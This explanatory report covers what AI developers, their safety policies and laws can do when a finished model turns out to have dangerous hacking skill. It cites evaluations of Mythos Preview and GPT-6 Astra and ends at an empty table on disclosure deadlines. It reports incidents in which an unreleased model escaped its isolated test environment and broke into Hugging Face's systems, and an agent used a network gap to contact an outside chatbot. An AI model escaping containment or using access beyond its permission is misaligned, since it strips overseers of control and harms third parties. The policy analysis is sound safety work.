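# Options when a finished AI model is found to have dangerous hacking ability

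## How a finished model turns out to have dangerous hacking skill

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text and code and can write both. With the right tools attached, it can also carry out long jobs on a computer by itself. During 2026 the strongest of these models became able to break into widely used software, work that had until then taken experts days or weeks. Their developers did not necessarily aim for this. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, which saw the extent of the model's hacking skill only after its own staff had started trying it out. When a company discovers such skill this late, it has already paid to train a model that is useful for much besides hacking, and somebody has to decide what to do with it.

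### The stages of a model's life

The developer begins with main training, or pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous quantity of text and code. This produces the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. During main training, the developer can still change the material the model learns from, or stop. Once main training ends, the model is "finished" in a loose sense. Its broad abilities are in place, and the developer can no longer remove one just by leaving material out of the training data.

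Fine-tuning follows, a shorter and more targeted stage of training that turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. It can also add skill, for instance when the developer rewards the model for solving programming problems. Developers save snapshots of the model along the way, and these can differ a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanies the model, mentions a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which testers use for some measurements of raw ability. During fine-tuning, the developer has most control over what the model refuses and how careful it is.

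The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff use the model. The developer can still send the model back for more fine-tuning, and it decides who may use the model, which systems it can reach and who monitors it. A model that can hack is already a hazard at this stage because it runs inside the company's own network. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had held such a review. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that such a check could now block internal use.

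Release is the last stage, and the developer's options afterwards depend on how it releases the model. A developer that gives outsiders access through its own servers can still add filters, bar users or withdraw the model altogether. It can do none of these things if it publishes the weights for download (open weights), because nobody can recall the copies.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make the software do something it should not. It is called a zero-day if the software's makers do not yet know about it. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability, for example to run the attacker's commands on the victim's machine.

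An attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats these as two separate skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A proof of concept falls between the two and demonstrates that a flaw is real. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Many real bugs only crash a program.

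Mythos Preview found some flaws that it could not exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in software that cloud companies use to keep one customer's programs apart from another's. The model could not turn it into a working exploit. It also found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Taking full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account was easier, and Anthropic had nearly a dozen examples of the model doing this by combining two to four flaws.

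Finding flaws and writing exploits also help different people. A defender who learns of a flaw can repair it without writing an exploit, so a model that only finds flaws tends to help defenders more. Exploit writing is the rarer skill, and most attackers lack it. But defenders can use exploits too. A working exploit proves to a busy software maker that a report deserves attention, and Carlini and colleagues describe a serious flaw they might have dismissed as harmless had the model not exploited it. Attackers do not always need to find flaws themselves, because a published software fix points to the flaw it repairs, and many machines go without the fix for some time. From a list of 100 known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview picked 40 that looked exploitable, and it succeeded in more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them.

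### Why the skill comes to light late

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. A model that can repair a program has much of the ability needed to attack it. This overlap makes hacking skill hard to predict, because no single stage of training is devoted to it. It also means that a developer cannot easily make a model better at programming without making it better at hacking.

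The usual tests did not give much warning either, because they had become too easy for the model. Cybench is a public set of hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles Anthropic ran on each of ten tries. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws from a description, it scored 0.83 against 0.67 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which looks like steady progress. But a test can't measure the full ability of a model that gets nearly everything right. Cheng and colleagues wrote that when Anthropic announced the model, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability.

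The third difficulty is elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing power that testers use to draw out what a model can do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how much this matters. It covers a set of tasks, each capped at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The cap keeps results comparable from year to year, but the institute accepts that it understates what the newest models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after the testers lifted the cap.

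Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at some break-in in 0.5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 5% for ten attempts and over 99% for a thousand. A tester who tries ten times will therefore usually report that the model cannot do the task, while an attacker who can pay for a thousand tries with the same model will almost certainly get in.

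Real attempts are not fully independent, since every copy of a model has the same blind spots. The thousands of scans that found no remote Linux exploit probably failed because the task was beyond the model, rather than because of bad luck. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Automatic checkers do this almost perfectly for errors in how a program handles memory, the most common kind of serious flaw. No such checker exists for flaws in a program's logic, so a person may have to read all the reports from a thousand attempts.

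Finally, the model keeps changing, so a developer's accurate measurement of it can be out of date a month later. The institute tested one snapshot of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and then received a newer one, which did markedly better on the same tests.

### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

The first early version of Mythos went into internal use on 24 February 2026. That month Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to stress-test its models, tried to find out what harm it could cause and was staggered by the result, according to a Bloomberg account reproduced in part in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. Over the following weeks a small team tested the model on real software. In March, Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but not of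 Mythos, which the company was already using internally.

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders. Anthropic's safety policy had not required the restriction.

The most quoted figure comes from a test on the web browser Firefox. Anthropic's researchers had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for a set of flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages, and it produced two working ones in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and came part of the way in 29 more cases. The researchers supplied the flaws, so the test measured the ability to exploit flaws, not to find them. They also ran it without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a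 compromised page, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's computer unaided. The exploits did not each use a different flaw, either. In the formal version of the test, with 250 trials, almost every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two and reran the test, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. In all, it could exploit four of the flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

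A second test used OSS-Fuzz, a collection of open-source projects that automated tools check constantly for bugs. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand projects and graded the worst result on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate targets, all of them up to date with software fixes. It probably could have reached level 5 on more targets with more than one run per entry point.

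A thousand runs searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls, turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the internet's basic connection protocol. They also produced several dozen lesser findings. The whole search cost under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The relevant figure is therefore the cost of the whole search, which a small criminal group could still afford.

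The model could find and exploit flaws without expert guidance. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening to find a way into a program and had a working exploit by morning. With no human help after the first request, it also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, that let anyone on the internet take full control of a server. An outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

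Most of this was Anthropic's account of its own product, and at first outsiders could check little of it. Software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and Anthropic would not describe the rest. It did have contractors review 198 of the model's reports by hand, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

### What outside testers found

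The AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. A simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", was more informative. It has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and results were still improving at that limit. The model got stuck on a second network, built around industrial control systems. Neither network had active defenders or a penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold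 inside.

The newer snapshot finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network in 3 of 10. In February, the AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above that trend, though two models are too few to establish a new one.

Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence in June and reached mixed conclusions. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Two new academic benchmarks, both harder than anything available in April, also suggest that it is ahead. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of the flaws it was meant to use,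 compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 and GPT-5.5 on two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and more searching finds more flaws, so the rise doesn't prove that the model is better at finding them. The best counterexample is curl, a small and heavily audited program for moving data across the internet. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over it, and Mythos Preview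 added one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This one case doesn't settle the question, because curl may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious.

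If that is right, the dangerous novelty in April was the second half of an attack. The first half was already on sale.

### Which models have caught up

GPT-5.5 was clearly behind the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners had, although the lead looked short at first. Within a month of the announcement, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 for an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. Axios, in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

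OpenAI's next model closed the gap, at least on one measure. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, by the security vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's own ExploitBench scores of 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Anthropic's successor model, Mythos 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the benchmark's flaws in training, so it built a new test from more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing firm Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, reported that Astra had broken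 through a hardened browser. OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have pushed the model harder.

By December, models were also beating the institute's simulations. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

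Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that they matched or outperformed Mythos 5 on the company's hacking tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding flaws. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards around hacking, but organisations must apply for Mythos.

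Open-weight models, which no developer can restrict after release, lag behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was comparable on hacking tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The institute cautions that this does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview made. Still, a developer deciding what to do with a dangerous finished model should probably expect open-weight models to match it within months.

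### The six options

Such a developer can do six things, and it can combine several of them.

1. It can delay release, holding the model back while it builds safeguards or while software makers repair their flaws.
2. It can give the model only to vetted defenders, people whose identity and purpose it has checked and who use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities.
3. It can release a reduced version, or release in stages, with more users or more ability at each step.
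4. It can block dangerous requests, leaving the skill in the model and relying on trained refusals and on safety classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and stop the harmful ones.
5. It can retrain the model to remove the skill itself, a process that researchers call unlearning.
6. It can keep the model secret, using it internally and telling nobody outside what it can do.

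## What company policies and the law require

Company policies and laws limit a developer's choice among these options. Each of the largest AI companies has published a safety policy saying what it will do when a model becomes dangerous, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on this. Most of these rules are older than Mythos Preview, and they require little of a developer that discovers hacking ability after finishing a model.

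### If-then commitments

The company policies mostly consist of if-then commitments. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability that it would consider dangerous, and promises to test its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model, uses it internally or trains it further. These commitments are appealing because people can agree on them without agreeing about when dangerous models will arrive. A company that thinks the danger is decades away can readily make the promise, since it doesn't expect to need the safeguards soon.

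*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists what AI companies' safety policies have in common. Companies describe when they would halt development because a dangerous ability had appeared before the safeguards were ready. They also say they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to publish such policies. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

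Such a commitment does not address a dangerous skill that no threshold covers. It also fails if the test comes too late or understates what the model can do, because the company may already be using the model internally without the safeguards.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out today. It might do this by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target by itself, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, without human help, in many well-protected systems that people depend on. It also reaches Critical if it can invent a new kind of attack and carry it out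 against a well-protected target, given only a goal.

High generally calls for safeguards before release, and Critical calls for them during development too. For hacking, however, OpenAI must protect even a High model's weights from theft during development and, before using the model internally at large scale, have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The framework's reason is that a model that hacks well and can work alone for long periods might get past the barriers and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

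Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the Critical capability level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which the framework does not yet do. At the time of publication, OpenAI had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can order a deeper investigation, and then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership may reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. But the framework ties most of this testing to deployment. It covers a model used only by OpenAI's staff if the model works as an agent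 and is a substantial advance, and it allows for a test during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk.

Several of the six options would satisfy the framework at the High level. OpenAI could train the model to refuse and show that jailbreaks do not defeat the refusals, monitor users and stop the harmful ones in time, or give the model only to people it trusts. It would not have to remove the skill. According to the framework's change log, reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

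OpenAI's framework is vague about how good these safeguards must be. They have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique by AI Lab Watch, called the framework clearly better than the previous one. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and that the framework therefore isn't much of a commitment.

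### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model, but it did not do so in time. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. In the meantime, it had stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

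The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, still has sections on the High and Critical levels.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than its framework has, partly because of an accident in July. During an internal hacking evaluation, an unreleased research model got out of its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. An if-then commitment can fail in the same way when a developer's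 own low estimate of a model determines how closely it watches that model. OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory for training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest account of the new practice. It divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the evidence of safety is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

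During research, the model has no internet access and OpenAI monitors everything it produces. A central control can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI treats this move as a major change in risk because the model may then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. It also applies the same safety classifiers for hacking misuse to its own staff as to the public.

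An incident on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face accident, showed that the isolation still had a gap. During a training task, an agent used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

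These reviews make it more likely that OpenAI will find a dangerous skill before its staff start using the model widely. But they are current practice, which the company can change more easily than a published threshold.

### Anthropic's retreat from the pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. Anthropic also promised that if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to make them safe, it would pause training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up.

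Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but it dropped its fixed tests. Staff would have to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was still well short of a threshold. Anthropic had found that tests written in advance could miss new risks or trigger alarms too early. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that one round of tests had been three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as giving the model several tries and keeping the best.

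In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May it stopped requiring its third level of security to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threats at that level mostly did not depend on theft by employees. Eight days after this change took effect, Anthropic first applied that level of protection, to Claude Opus 4.

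It was also becoming harder to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The rewrite also removed the unconditional promise to pause. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps this structure.

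Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose the same risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

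Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic will delay its own model until it can do the same. A model is "highly capable" if it can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, so hacking ability alone, however great, does not qualify a model.

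### Why the policy did not cover Mythos Preview

The policy's table of thresholds has four rows. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage in important settings, and the fourth the automation of research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons development. None covers hacking, so Anthropic could write in the system card for Mythos Preview that its decision to restrict the model did not stem from the policy.

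Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking even before the February rewrite, which took effect on the day the first early version of Mythos went into internal use. From October 2024, the older policy listed cyber operations as an area to investigate and suggested that Anthropic might consider tiered access or a phased release for models with advanced cyber skills. Anthropic did something close to this in April, though it had never promised to.

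OpenAI's framework would almost certainly have rated Mythos Preview as High, because the model could find and exploit serious flaws by itself, and a High rating would have required safeguards before release. Anthropic could have written a similar threshold but had instead reserved the right to act without one. Version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect five days before the announcement of Mythos Preview, made explicit that the company could pause whenever it thought fit. That discretion helped in April, but it also leaves the company free to release such a model, and outsiders have no promise to hold it to.

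The policy's rules on internal models have the same gap. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly, but only if the risks come from misaligned models or automated research. Hacking skill therefore matters only indirectly, for example if it would help a model escape control.

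### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic defends the change by pointing to a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from shared restraint but nobody gains from showing it alone. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, society will still soon face equally capable models, perhaps with weaker protections. The developer that stopped will have fallen behind, and can no longer do safety research on the strongest models or have much influence on policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

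One objection is that every developer can make the same argument. If each believes that its own pause would only help its rivals, none of them pauses, and all of them can call this the responsible choice. A firm public promise was one way to avoid this, because other companies and governments could rely on it and cite it. Anthropic's conditional promises are meant to serve part of the same purpose, but the company admits that it often will not know enough about its rivals to tell whether the conditions hold. Separately, Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, warned in *Time* magazine in February that without sharp thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

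Both sides have a point, and much depends on what a pause would achieve before rivals catch up. A pause over hacking ability can have a lasting benefit, because once a software maker has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the repair, attackers can no longer use that flaw, whoever releases the next model. A few months' delay by the leading developer can therefore help even if no rival slows down. The collective-action argument is much stronger against an indefinite pause, or against a pause by a company that is already behind. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning in its promise to delay when it has a clear lead. If that promise had covered hacking, it might well have applied to Mythos Preview.

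The other companies' policies also take rivals into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. This is stricter than Anthropic's approach because it starts from a rule and allows an exception. Google warned in the February 2025 version of its policy that its adherence might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar rules.

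### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the level for hacking when it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This definition emphasizes expected harm, while OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do. A forecast of harm depends on who the attackers are and how good the defences are, so two careful people could study the same test results and disagree about whether a model had reached the level.

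Google's policy sets an alert threshold below the level of hacking ability that triggers extra requirements, to give the company early warning. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the higher level. For a model that reaches the higher level, the policy requires Google to strengthen the security of the weights and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body within the company must approve the safety case before general release. The policy extends these reviews to large-scale internal use for models that speed up AI research, but not for models that can hack.

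### What the law compels

A law is firmer than a company policy because a government can fine a company for breaking the law. But US state laws mainly concern disclosure, and only the European rules include a real power to keep a model off the market.

| Rule | Must the developer test? | Must it report? | Must it delay? | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | As its own published framework provides | Yes, at release and after serious incidents | Only if its own framework provides for it | Covered |
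| New York's RAISE Act | As its own published framework provides | Yes, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Only if its own framework provides for it | Covered |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Mostly not covered if use is purely internal |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and handle catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But developers largely decide what to promise, and they may change the framework later if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

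The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. It is less clear whether the law covers an attack that a criminal runs himself with exploits the model wrote.

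The companies handle these legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which sometimes goes further and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 that covers hacking, where its voluntary policy has a gap.

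Under SB 53, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model does not have to announce it at once. The 15-day reporting deadline applies to critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe that has happened, and an unused ability is not one. If the developer releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. If it keeps the model in-house, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see the summaries sent to the office. The law also protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, so the authorities may learn of the ability from them.

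New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have bound a developer with a model like Mythos Preview, whatever the developer's own policy said. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

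The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Developers must test such models, including by simulated attack, and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the code names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

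Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take further measures, which can include restricting the model or withholding it from the market. The developer makes that judgement but must justify it in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

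The European rules are weak when a developer never releases its model. The act applies to models that companies put on the European market, and it largely does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes. A developer that found dangerous hacking ability in a model and never released it could therefore have greater legal obligations in California, where the state would at least expect a confidential summary, than in the EU.

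US federal testing of AI models before release began as a voluntary arrangement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to their major new models before and after release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a federal review process. But an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself create new duties for private companies, so any power to make a developer delay a release would have to come from an existing statute. When OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra two months after the order, it wrote that it would work with government agencies to test the model, but did not mention any obligation to wait for their approval.

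## What software security's disclosure rules offer

Security researchers faced a smaller version of this decision long before AI. Someone who finds a vulnerability in another party's software has information that could help people fix it or exploit it. Researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic already follows this practice for flaws its models find. It is less clear whether the same rules suit the models themselves.

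### From private report to publication

ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) is an international standard for software makers that receive reports of security flaws. The finder first sends the maker a private report explaining the flaw and how to reproduce it. The maker acknowledges the report and checks it, because many reports are wrong or describe harmless bugs. If the flaw is real, the maker writes a fix, tests it and releases it with an advisory, a public notice listing the affected products and what to install. The finder then publishes the technical details, often after a further wait so that users can install the fix. Security people call the period of silence before publication an embargo.

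If the maker does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. CERT/CC then tries to contact the maker and normally plans to publish the flaw 45 days after its first attempt. If the maker replies, CERT/CC helps develop and test the fix and notify other companies whose products contain the same code.

### Why there is a deadline

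A software maker has little reason to hurry to fix a flaw its customers don't know about, because repairs cost money and the customers can't complain. A deadline puts pressure on the maker because the finder will publish the flaw whether or not a fix is ready. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre publishes 45 days after the first report, even if no fix exists. Publishing without a fix puts users at risk, but attackers may already know about the flaw, and users who learn of it can at least switch off the affected feature.

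Other organisations allow more time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the industry convention at 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if the maker produces one sooner. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero team, which looks for zero-days, has given makers 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 days to install it.

These periods made sense while attackers were unlikely to find the same flaw during the embargo and needed time to work out a flaw from its fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argued that AI has undermined both assumptions. Several people with similar models may now find the same bug, and attackers can study a fix and exploit the flaw almost immediately. The extra 30 days therefore gave users a false sense of secrecy. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they often discuss and write their fixes in public. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents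 Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn these public clues into working exploits before users have a fix.

Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines within four days of each other in November 2026. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now sets one fixed period, counted from the vulnerability report, while Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets periods that vary by severity.

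| Organisation | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
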